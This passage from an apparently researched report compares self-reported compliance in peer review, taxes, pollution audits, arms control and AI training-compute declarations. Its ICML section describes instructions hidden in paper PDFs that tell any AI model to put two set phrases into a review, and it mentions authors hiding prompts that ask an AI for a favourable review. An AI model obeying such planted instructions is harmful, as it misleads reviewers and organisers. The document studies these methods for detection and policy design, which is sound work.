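Some authors probably fail to disclose AI use because the rules are unclear. Matsubara notes that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a text but not when it checks grammar. A chatbot that corrects an awkward sentence may be both editing and checking grammar. Glynn wants publishers to remove exemptions for "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Aldawsari, 2026) proposes keeping such distinctions but replacing yes-or-no statements with requirements that depend on the risk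 of each use. Glynn's rule would be easier to apply, but if nearly everyone has to disclose something, readers will find it harder to spot the disclosures that matter.

The design of the form clearly matters at *JAMA Network Open*, where many more authors disclosed AI use on the form than in print. Yet with a required question, only 2.7 percent disclosed AI use across the JAMA Network and 5.7 percent at BMJ, so asking everyone is not enough to get high disclosure rates. ICLR authors work in a field where AI use is ordinary, so more of them have something to disclose, and c, what an author loses by admitting it, is probably lower.

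Authors also had more reason to fear staying silent, because ICLR announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use without a full review. An author who had used AI to polish a paper could protect it from that charge by disclosing this in two sentences. Mohapatra and Pruthi similarly describe disclosure as a defence against a detector's mistakes.

The published figures can't separate the effects of the form, the field and the threat of punishment on disclosure. A publisher could separate them by randomly giving some authors a single yes-or-no question and others a list of tasks, and telling half of each group that it would run a detector. It could then compare how many flagged papers in each group came with a disclosure of AI use.

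### Checks on the paper and its authors

To enforce ICLR's rules, the organisers use detectors to pick out papers that may contain a lot of AI text, then pass those papers to area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing. Because detectors make mistakes, ICLR acts only if an area chair or a more senior colleague finds concrete evidence of problems such as false claims or invented references.

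That protects honest authors from a detector's errors. But like the court certifications, the rule mostly catches people who were careless as well as failing to disclose their AI use, since an area chair will find no concrete evidence in a paper with sound results and real references.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee allows authors to use AI but is concerned that AI now makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference also limits each author to five submissions and publishes the submissions with their authors' names, so a bad paper can damage a reputation even if the conference rejects it.

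Like an oral exam, the video tests understanding rather than authorship, which suits a conference that allows AI. But an author can rehearse from a chatbot's script, and reviewers can't ask follow-up questions of a recording. Live interviews would be a stronger test, but interviewing one author per submission for 15 minutes would take STOC more than 400 hours. Its public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

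## The ICML 2026 test of reviewers who agreed not to use AI

Conferences ask both authors and reviewers about AI. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) told most of its 17,886 reviewers not to use language models and made them confirm on each review form that they had obeyed. The organisers then used a hidden mark in the papers, a detector and an anonymous survey to measure how many had obeyed.

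### Two policies and a signature

ICML had banned AI in reviewing altogether the year before. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain why the organisers gave up on a single rule. Of the 74 past reviewers who answered one of their surveys, about 40 percent strongly preferred a ban and about 30 percent strongly preferred being allowed to use AI. The organisers therefore offered both:

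- The conservative policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing. It exempted only inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers.
- The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand the paper and related work, and to polish their own text. They could not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, an outline, questions for the authors or the review itself.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that ICML asked 16,824 reviewers beforehand which policy they wanted. 16 percent preferred the ban, 34 percent preferred the permissive policy and 50 percent would accept either. ICML had warned that it might have to override some preferences for the permissive policy, but it put nobody who had stated that preference under the ban. Everyone under the ban had said they preferred it or would accept it, except for 486 reviewers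 whom area chairs invited late without asking their preference, and the reviewers of a small separate track for position papers.

Some reviewers may have agreed to the ban reluctantly. Authors could insist that only reviewers under the ban assess their paper, and they did so for 29 percent of papers. Any of those authors who also served as reviewers had to be willing to follow the ban themselves. A researcher who used AI for reviewing but didn't want it used to review their own work therefore had a reason to accept the ban.

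On the review form, each reviewer affirmed a statement that ICML had published in its instructions: "I have fully complied with the ICML 2026 policy for LLM use in reviewing". They also acknowledged that ICML could reject their own papers if they had not complied. That made the statement a certification, like a lawyer's. But the form offered only one answer, so nobody could use it to admit breaking the rule. In the terms used earlier, h was zero, and the chance that a signature was false was the share of signers who had broken the rule.

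Agarwal and colleagues expected that share to be "non-negligible, but not rampant". They based this on past reviewers' answers about whether they would obey a ban they didn't want, and warned readers to treat those answers with great caution. They also hoped that reviewers who had mostly opted in would be less inclined to resist.

### How the hidden instructions worked

The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any AI model to include both phrases in its review. If a review contained both, someone had almost certainly given the paper to a model. A person checked every flagged review in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

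The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Its main advantage over a detector is that organisers can limit false alarms without knowing how people write.

Suppose an honest reviewer's text contains k of the W phrases in the dictionary. If the organisers picked one phrase for the paper at random, the chance that they picked one of those k is k/W. They draw a new phrase for each paper, and the reviewer's style can't influence the draw, whereas a detector might repeatedly flag a reviewer who naturally writes like a chatbot.

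For a whole conference, these chances add up:

chance of even one false flag ≤ M/W

Here M is the number of accidental matches, counting every dictionary phrase that appears in every human-written review. With one phrase per paper, ICML could not have relied on this limit. If each of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained eight dictionary phrases by accident, M would be 424,000, and the organisers could expect two or three false flags. Requiring two phrases makes an accident far less likely. Eight phrases form 28 pairs, and the dictionary contains about 14.4 billion pairs, so the limit falls to

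53,000 × 28 / 14.4 billion ≈ 1 in 10,000

Eight is an assumption, chosen because it reproduces the organisers' calculation of a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging at least one review under the ban.

Rao and colleagues also had to replace the usual test for many texts at once, which divides the permitted error equally among them. Keeping the chance of any false flag below 1 percent across 10,000 reviews would require a false-positive rate of one in a million for each review. A list of 1,200 possible opening phrases, one of the kinds they tried, can't get that rate below one in 1,200, so the usual test would never flag anyone. Their test first counts the matches across the whole collection, without looking at which phrase belongs to which paper. If there are too many, it sets aside the reviews or phrases responsible for most of them. In a trial on more than 10,000 reviews, it produced no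 false flags.

The mark also has to appear when a model writes the review. In the best set-up that Rao and colleagues tested, 98.6 percent of AI-written reviews contained it. ICML's organisers tested newer models shortly before the submission deadline, and with most of them the mark appeared more than 80 percent of the time.

### 795 reviews and 497 rejected papers

In March 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) announced that the organisers had used the mark to flag 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1.5 percent of the reviews under the ban and about 4.5 percent of the reviewers. The organisers deleted the flagged reviews. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool, along with all their reviews, because the mark had appeared in more than half of each person's reviews.

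ICML requires each paper to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 reviewers were serving in that role. The organisers rejected the 497 papers that had nominated them, about 2 percent of all submissions. The rejections made F, the penalty for a false signature, large for researchers whose careers depend on such papers. They also punished co-authors, who may not have known how their colleague wrote a review.

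The same test flagged about 2.9 percent of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, but the organisers took no action on those. That policy allowed reviewers to give the paper to a model, so the phrases didn't prove a violation. They show whether a model processed the paper, which the ban prohibited, but not whether the assessment came from the reviewer or the model, which is what the permissive policy was about.

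### The detector and the survey

Kim and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, used a randomised experiment to measure what the ban changed. They randomly assigned reviewers who would accept either policy, and whose assigned papers all allowed both, to the ban (1,008 reviewers) or the permissive policy (912). They ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, the detector that did well in the independent tests. It classed 48.2 percent of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4 percent under the permissive policy. It classed the rest as AI-generated or mixed.

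In July, after the conference had made its decisions, the organisers sent an anonymous survey to everyone who had reviewed or overseen reviewing, except those already caught breaking the ban. Of the 732 respondents who said they had reviewed under the ban, 165 (22.5 percent) admitted using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 91.5 percent said they had used one, and 36.5 percent admitted at least one use that the policy prohibited.

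| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written (randomised reviewers) | 51.8% | 64.6% |
| Reviewers who said they had used AI (survey) | 22.5% | 91.5% |

### Why the three figures differ

The mark gives the lowest figure because it catches only the most careless use, mainly by reviewers who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the form. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a theorem and then wrote the review alone also broke the ban, but the chatbot's phrases would not have reached the review. The permissive column shows how little the mark catches. More than 90% of those reviewers said they had used AI, but the mark appeared in fewer than 3% of their reviews. Models that ignored the instruction account for little of this gap. If a fifth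 of the pasted reviews went undetected for that reason, the total under the ban would rise only from 795 to about 1,000.

The mark and detector figures are shares of reviews, while the survey figure is a share of reviewers, who wrote nearly five reviews each on average. A reviewer who used AI on one of five reviews counts fully toward the survey figure but only a fifth as much toward the detector figure. The survey figure should therefore be at least as high as the detector figure. Under the ban it was less than half as high, so the difference in units makes the gap harder to explain.

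Leaving the caught reviewers out of the survey accounts for a few points. Adding them back would raise the 22.5 percent to about 26.

The people who answered the survey may also have been unusually conscientious. Only about 7 percent of reviewers responded, and 41 percent of them had won the conference's top award for reviewing, compared with 25 percent of all reviewers. Kim and colleagues adjusted for the awards, which raised the survey's figure only to 23.3 percent. But this adjustment can't correct for rule-breakers who ignored the survey.

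Another 154 reviewers said they were unsure of their policy or skipped the question. Judging from the survey totals, about 108 of them had used AI, a much higher rate than among those who said they were under the ban. Kim and colleagues suggest that some had forgotten their policy and others were reluctant to reveal it. If all 108 had been under the ban, about a third of the reviewers under it would have admitted using AI.

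Polished text probably explains some of the remaining gap. Polishing with a chatbot broke the ban, but grammar checkers were exempt, and some may now contain language models. A reviewer who let one rework some sentences could truthfully say in the survey that they hadn't used AI, even though Pangram classed the review as mixed. In the tests on polished reviews, about a quarter of human reviews that a model had lightly edited didn't get Pangram's "Human" label. But polishing could close the gap only if nearly every honest reviewer had polished nearly every review.

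Comparing the two policies suggests that some reviewers who used AI under the ban either hid it even in an anonymous survey or didn't respond. Where AI was allowed, the share of reviewers who admitted using it was higher than the detector's figure, as expected, because uses such as asking a model to explain a paper leave no AI text in the review. Such uses must also have occurred under the ban, so honest answers from a representative group should again have exceeded the detector's figure, but the share who admitted using AI was far below it.

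These figures also give a rough estimate of p, the chance of being caught, which is usually unknown for AI use. About 11,300 reviewers were under the ban. If the survey is right, roughly 2,900 of them broke it, including those caught, and p was about 17 percent. If every reviewer whose text Pangram didn't class as human broke the rule, at least half of the reviewers did, and p was at most about 9 percent. By Pangram's figures, the mark appeared in only about 3 percent of the reviews that contained AI text, so its absence is almost no evidence that a review is free of AI text.

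### What the ban changed

The ban did change how people worked. Only chance determined which of the randomised reviewers were under it, so the 13-percentage-point difference in human-written reviews is an effect of the rule. With 500 reviews in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from 7 to 19 points. In the survey, 62 percent of the reviewers who explained why they hadn't used AI mentioned obeying the policy.

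More than one in five reviewers who agreed not to use AI still used it, by the survey's count, which is probably too low. Under either policy, reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed too many papers, too little time or uncertainty about what help was acceptable. Uncertainty is a weak excuse under a complete ban, except about tools like grammar checkers.

Reviewers who had asked for the ban kept to it better, though far from perfectly. Pangram classed 59 percent of their reviews as human-written, compared with 47 percent for reviewers who had said they would accept either policy and then had to follow the ban. Those who asked for the ban may have taken the promise more seriously, or they may have used less AI anyway. Everyone signed the same form, so the experiment can't show whether signing it made any difference.

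Authors who had insisted on the ban got much less protection from reviewers' promise not to use AI than it seemed to offer. Pangram classified only 50.6 percent of the reviews of their papers as human-written.

It is less clear whether the broken promises affected which papers ICML accepted. The organisers randomly chose 1,686 papers whose authors allowed either policy, gave them only reviewers who were under the ban, and compared them with 15,191 that stayed under the permissive policy. ICML accepted 27.0 percent of the first group and 26.5 percent of the second, and average scores differed by 0.01 on a six-point scale. Reviews in the second group were about 7 percent longer. This is good evidence that the choice of policy hardly affected the outcome, but weaker evidence about the effect of AI itself, because many reviewers under the ban used it and some reviewers of the permissive-policy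 papers were under the ban.

The rules for area chairs may have been even less effective. ICML told them that it did not permit generative AI in their work "in any form", yet 75 of the 160 who answered the survey had used a language model for that work. Kim and colleagues say the chairs had no specific guidance, so some had probably never noticed the rule.

### Objections to the hidden instructions

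NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, put hidden instructions in its papers later in 2026, and some reviewers objected publicly. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who argued that a trap presuming bad faith damages the relationship peer review depends on. Reviewers are mostly unpaid volunteers, and fewer may be willing to help a conference that makes them feel like suspects.

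The test also raises a question of consent. ICML's reviewers had agreed to the ban, and the organisers had announced in December that they planned to use automated tools to detect AI use. But ICML's published policy didn't mention altering the papers. Authors had even less say over the text the conference was adding to their work. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the NeurIPS instruction in the organisers' copy of her own paper. Telling everyone in advance would have answered this objection but made the mark less useful.

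Hidden instructions can also harm an innocent author. Conferences forbid authors from hiding prompts that ask an AI for a good review, and a reviewer who finds hidden text can't easily tell who put it there. Auer at first rejected a paper because of hidden text, then withdrew the flag after finding similar text in a second paper. NeurIPS told reviewers who reported the text not to penalise the papers, but this only helped papers whose reviewers wrote in. ICML had tried to prevent the problem two days after reviewing began by announcing that it would not penalise papers for prompts that only tried to detect AI use.

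The guarantee against false flags depends on the random draw of phrases. The Transmitter reports that one phrase NeurIPS used was "This work addresses the central challenge". An honest reviewer could easily write that, so finding it is strong evidence of AI use only if the organisers chose it for that paper at random from a long list.

ICML's organisers concede that the mark isn't hard to defeat, particularly once people know about it, as they did for almost the whole review period. Several survey respondents praised the idea but called it "already obsolete". The mark may keep catching people who paste without reading, but p will probably fall as people who intend to break the rule learn to expect it.

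Agarwal and colleagues defend the penalties by arguing that peer review depends on trust, and that letting people break rules they had agreed to would destroy it. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who helped develop the method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support". He was giving his impression, not a count, but authors who had received pasted reviews had good reason to approve. The organisers' position is stronger for ICML than it would be for a conference that imposes one rule on everyone, because nearly all the people ICML punished had been offered another policy.

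Survey respondents also proposed replacements for the mark. Some wanted conferences to punish reviewers for bad reviews whether or not they had used AI, which would avoid the need to prove AI use. Others wanted the conference to supply its own AI tool and keep the logs, but reviewers could still use a different tool, as students can when their school provides a logged system.

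## Self-reporting in tax, pollution and arms control

ICML could only estimate how many reviewers had lied, because most of the evidence was in the reviewers' own chat accounts. Tax offices, pollution regulators and weapons inspectors have relied for much longer on self-reports from people and governments with a lot to gain from false reports. In several cases, someone later checked the reports by auditing the accounts, measuring the smoke again or entering the building, so there are figures on how often the reports were true.

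### Income that somebody else reports

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, analysed an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, in which the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half. Danish employers, banks and pension funds report wages, interest and pensions directly to the authority. People had evaded tax on well under 1 percent of this income, but on roughly 40 percent of the income that only they reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income.

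The title asks whether people pay because they dislike cheating (m in the disclosure inequality) or because they can't get away with it (p). Traits such as sex, age and church membership predicted evasion much less well than whether a person had any self-reported income. The following year, the authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. The letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties. Danish employees who misreported their wages were already almost certain to be caught, because the authority had a second figure to compare, so a letter couldn't raise that risk much.

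American figures show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (Johnson, Rose and Rosenbaum, 2024), a report from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), groups income by how much of it outsiders report. People misreport 1 percent of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. They misreport 6 percent of income that outsiders report but don't withhold tax from, such as interest and pensions, and 55 percent of income with little or no outside reporting. The IRS expected individuals to understate their 2022 income tax by $381 billion. Income with little or no outside reporting accounted for $179 billion of that, and wages for $9 billion.

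These percentages come from audits for 2014 to 2016, and the 2022 amounts assume people still behave the same way. An update was due in autumn 2025, but the 2022 estimate was still the latest in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The American rates include an allowance for income that auditors failed to find, while the Danish ones count only what auditors found, so 55 and 40 percent are not directly comparable.

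Outside reporting can't explain the whole difference between 1 and 55 percent. A shopkeeper has to work out profits and expenses, and will make more honest mistakes than an employee copying a number from a form. The Danish letters are better evidence that fear of exposure matters, because they went to randomly chosen people.

An employer's report also helps the tax office check that a tax return is complete, which most checks on AI use can't do for an attestation. The office compares the return with the employer's list of payments, so it notices a missing wage as easily as a wrong one. This works only while the employer has no reason to help the taxpayer hide income. A café that pays a waiter in cash to save on its own taxes leaves the wage off the list.

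### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

A regulator with no other figures to check a report against can have someone take measurements, but that person needs a reason to report them truthfully. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Many of these plants chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

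Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants, left 240 under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

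- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the plants under the old rules, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59 percent did. They had reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just under the limit, but only 19 percent were. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as legal.

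Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal, which brought the rate down to about 6 percent. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to a later research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved penalties such as closure for the worst violations. Water pollution fell clearly, but the drop in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

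The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show whether a central pool would have worked without the repeated readings.

The old rules already threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their certification, but almost nobody repeated their readings, so the penalty F was large and the chance of exposure p was close to zero. If one reading in five is repeated, an auditor who fakes ten readings has only about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) that nobody repeats any of them. Gujarat adopted the reform in January 2015.

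### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

Weapons inspectors have to work inside a country whose government may not want them there. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check it much as an accountant checks a warehouse:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the result is larger than measurement error can explain, material is missing or the records are wrong. But uranium that never entered the records appears in none of the four terms, so the balance can be perfect even if the state has a secret stockpile.

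Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections. After it lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a huge weapons programme, which Hirsch (2004) describes as far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected. According to DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, routine inspections had missed it because major parts were far from any declared site and had no obvious connection to one. Other parts were at declared sites, but in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter because routine visits covered only agreed points. Even after the war, Iraq turned away one inspection team in June 1991, as the IAEA recorded at the time.

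The IAEA and its members spent the next few years developing a remedy, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can adopt on top of its existing agreement. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes three main changes. The state must declare much more about its nuclear potential, the IAEA can question whether the declaration is complete, and inspectors can visit many more places when needed. The wider declaration includes uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces for microscopic particles and compare their findings with satellite images.

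The protocol can't prove that no secret plant exists, but it makes one harder to hide. A government with an undeclared enrichment plant now has to keep its mining figures, its equipment purchases, its buildings and the dust on their walls consistent with its false account. North Korea had shown how hard that can be in 1992, when it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's analysis of samples pointed to several.

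States can also withdraw from verification arrangements. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol until 2006 and again from 2016, then suspended it in February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### Syria's chemical declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention has always had inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and declared 41 facilities at 23 sites. By the following year, all the banned chemicals it had declared had left the country for destruction. The OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, as Al-Bab (2025) points out, though some people on social media took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

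Iraq had surprised its inspectors, but the OPCW doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration almost immediately. Its staff found gaps and contradictions and raised 26 issues. Of these, 19 were still open in June 2025, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). Inspectors could tell that the declaration was wrong but couldn't find what it left out.

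That changed only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government gave inspectors documents and access to sites, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons at places Syria had never listed, as Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports. France told the Security Council that the world was "only just beginning" to learn the extent of the hidden programme, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

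It took twelve years and a change of government to find those weapons. The inspections still achieved something, because Syria gave up the large stockpile it had declared, and it never got a clean report. A false declaration is less useful to a state when inspectors openly refuse to confirm it.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped draft it and was one of the three governments designated to hold its official copies. At about the time it signed, it began expanding its secret biological weapons programme into the largest in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them at Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation.

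In 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped the victims and found that on a single day most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. The United States had suspected a leak early on but couldn't prove it without access to the site.

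Members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but nobody was assigned to check them. The best information about Biopreparat came from one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four of its institutes in January 1991 and saw much that looked suspicious, but their hosts continued to deny everything. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992.

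Inspectors might not have uncovered the Soviet weapons program. The same fermenters can grow vaccines or weapons, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures within hours. The United States made similar arguments in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty, adding that visits could expose companies' trade secrets. But Soviet declarations faced even less scrutiny than Iraq's, because nobody had a routine right to check even the parts that might have been true.

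The regimes also differ in who pays the checker and what a liar has to fear:

| Self-report | Who else has evidence | Who pays the checker | After a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Employer | Government | Back taxes, interest and penalties |
| Income from self-employment | Often nobody | Government | The same, if an auditor finds out |
| Gujarat's old audits | Almost nobody | The plant | Loss of certification, mostly on paper |
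| Gujarat's new audits | Colleges that repeat readings | A central pool | Lower pay for the auditor from year two |
| Nuclear material | Satellites, suppliers, foreign intelligence | IAEA members jointly | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical weapons | Foreign intelligence, samples | OPCW members jointly | Loss of rights in the OPCW, referral to the UN |
| Biological weapons | Foreign intelligence, defectors | No standing inspectorate | Complaint to the Security Council, where five states have a veto |

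### Is computing power like uranium?

Some researchers want states to limit dangerous AI by treaty and look to nuclear inspections as a model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds plausible similarities. In both cases, inspectors would have to track items with civilian and military uses across a whole country, check companies as well as governments, protect secrets and face opponents with large resources. The main difference it identifies is that states probably care less about AI security than about nuclear weapons and so will accept less cost and intrusion, though that could change as the risks become more pressing.

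*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, and that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to a treaty that bans dangerous models, but a much weaker one to declarations of training compute, because inspectors can check physical things such as chips, buildings and electricity without knowing what the model will do.

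AI chips are easier to count when the training run is large. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute suits regulation because large training runs need many specialised chips, which are easy to quantify and come from very few suppliers. Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ operations and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a town. By contrast, the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that amount would fit in a half-litre bottle.

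But a developer can leave its chips in plain view and hide what they were used for. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years and leaves particles on walls, whereas a finished computation leaves no trace in the chip once somebody has deleted the records. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train an undeclared model in the afternoon. This resembles the Iraqi buildings at declared sites, except that an inspector could walk through every room and see only ordinary servers.

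An inspector could borrow the nuclear balance and apply it to time:

unaccounted compute = capacity of the chips × hours available − declared use − idle time

A company with 50,000 of these chips could perform about 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If its records left 16 percent of that unexplained, the gap could hide another run of 10²⁶ operations. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. They therefore use cameras and seals as well as accounts, and an AI inspector would similarly need evidence from the chips or the network about what had been running.

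A company's chips are thus easier to count than nuclear material, but how it used them is easier to hide. The advantage in counting could also shrink. Faster chips reduce the number needed for a given training run, and a developer that spread 32,000 chips over 30 sites would use about 1.5 megawatts at each, so each would look like an ordinary small data centre. More efficient training methods can make a model more capable without more compute, so a fixed compute limit would gradually catch less of what regulators worry about.

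A tax office may be a better comparison than the IAEA, because most declarations about training compute go from a company to a government that can fine it, demand documents and question its staff. The IAEA has no such power over a state. A developer that rents its chips resembles an employee, because the cloud company has its own record of the chip-hours it sold. That record is less independent if the cloud company owns part of the developer and would lose money from an unfavourable finding. A developer with its own data centres is closer to a self-employed person, whose income nobody else reports, although its chip supplier and electricity company would know roughly how much computing it could have done. If that developer also chooses and pays its own auditor, the regulator has the same arrangement that Gujarat abandoned for pollution audits.

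## What AI developers must declare about training runs

Developers usually estimate the training compute they declare, because they rarely count the operations one by one. Two honest engineers can therefore reach different totals for the same model, and the difference can determine whether a law applies to it.

### Working out the figure

The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D estimates C, the number of operations needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens. To predict each token, the computer multiplies once by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work, or four more operations per parameter. The total is six operations per parameter for each token.

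A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just under 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. The same model would reach that level at about 16.7 trillion tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters to process each token, N should count only the parameters used.

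A developer can also start from the chips:

C ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. PPC Land reports one of their examples, in which a model trained for 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips used 6.5 × 10²³ operations. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so that total implies 49 percent utilisation. A developer who assumed 40 percent would report 5.3 × 10²³ operations for the same run.

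An official can partly check one method against the other, because the chip-hours may appear on a cloud company's bill. If the first method gives 9 × 10²⁴ and the estimate from the bill is 1.5 × 10²⁵, the official can ask what the remaining chip-hours were used for. Smaller gaps prove little, because the guidelines require an estimate to be accurate only to within 30 percent, in the developer's best judgement. A developer could therefore acceptably declare 9 × 10²⁴ for a model that took 1.17 × 10²⁵.

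### Choices that move the total

Training most leading models involves much more than one pass over text. The table starts with the same model, at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and adds one activity at a time.

| What the developer adds to the count | Extra operations | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 2 trillion of the training tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.06 × 10²⁵ |
| An earlier run that failed after 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.02 × 10²⁵ |
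| Reinforcement learning on 1.5 trillion tokens, learning step only | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| The same reinforcement learning, including the writing of the answers | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.02 × 10²⁵ |

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Writing the answers takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training on them takes the usual six. In this example, a developer who leaves the operations for writing answers out of the total stays below the EU threshold.

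An introductory paragraph of the AI Act counts the computation used for activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. That covers the table's first row and probably the last. The failed run is more debatable. A developer could argue that it added nothing to the finished model, while an official could reply that the engineers learned from it. If the engineers restarted from a copy saved during the failed run, some of that run's computation contributed directly to the finished model.

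Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher", can change the figure most. Suppose a 10-billion-parameter student trains on 10 trillion tokens generated by the 100-billion-parameter model. The student's own training takes 6 × 10²³ operations. Including the operations used to generate the tokens brings the total to 2.6 × 10²⁴, and including the teacher's training brings it to 1.16 × 10²⁵. The highest figure is almost 20 times the lowest, and a developer could truthfully report either. The paragraph in the Act covers generating the tokens but doesn't mention the teacher's training.

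A single number is therefore hard to interpret, which is presumably why, according to PPC Land, an EU notification must include the method as well as the amount. According to Mondaq, developers must also keep records of how they made the estimate.

### The laws and what officials can inspect

Few of the current rules require a developer to give anyone its training compute.

| Rule | What a company declares | To whom | What the recipient can inspect |
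|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That a model has reached or will reach 10²⁵ operations, with the estimate and method | The Commission's AI Office | Documents, the model and its source code |
| California's SB 53 | Its safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, serious incidents | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Mostly what the developer sends |
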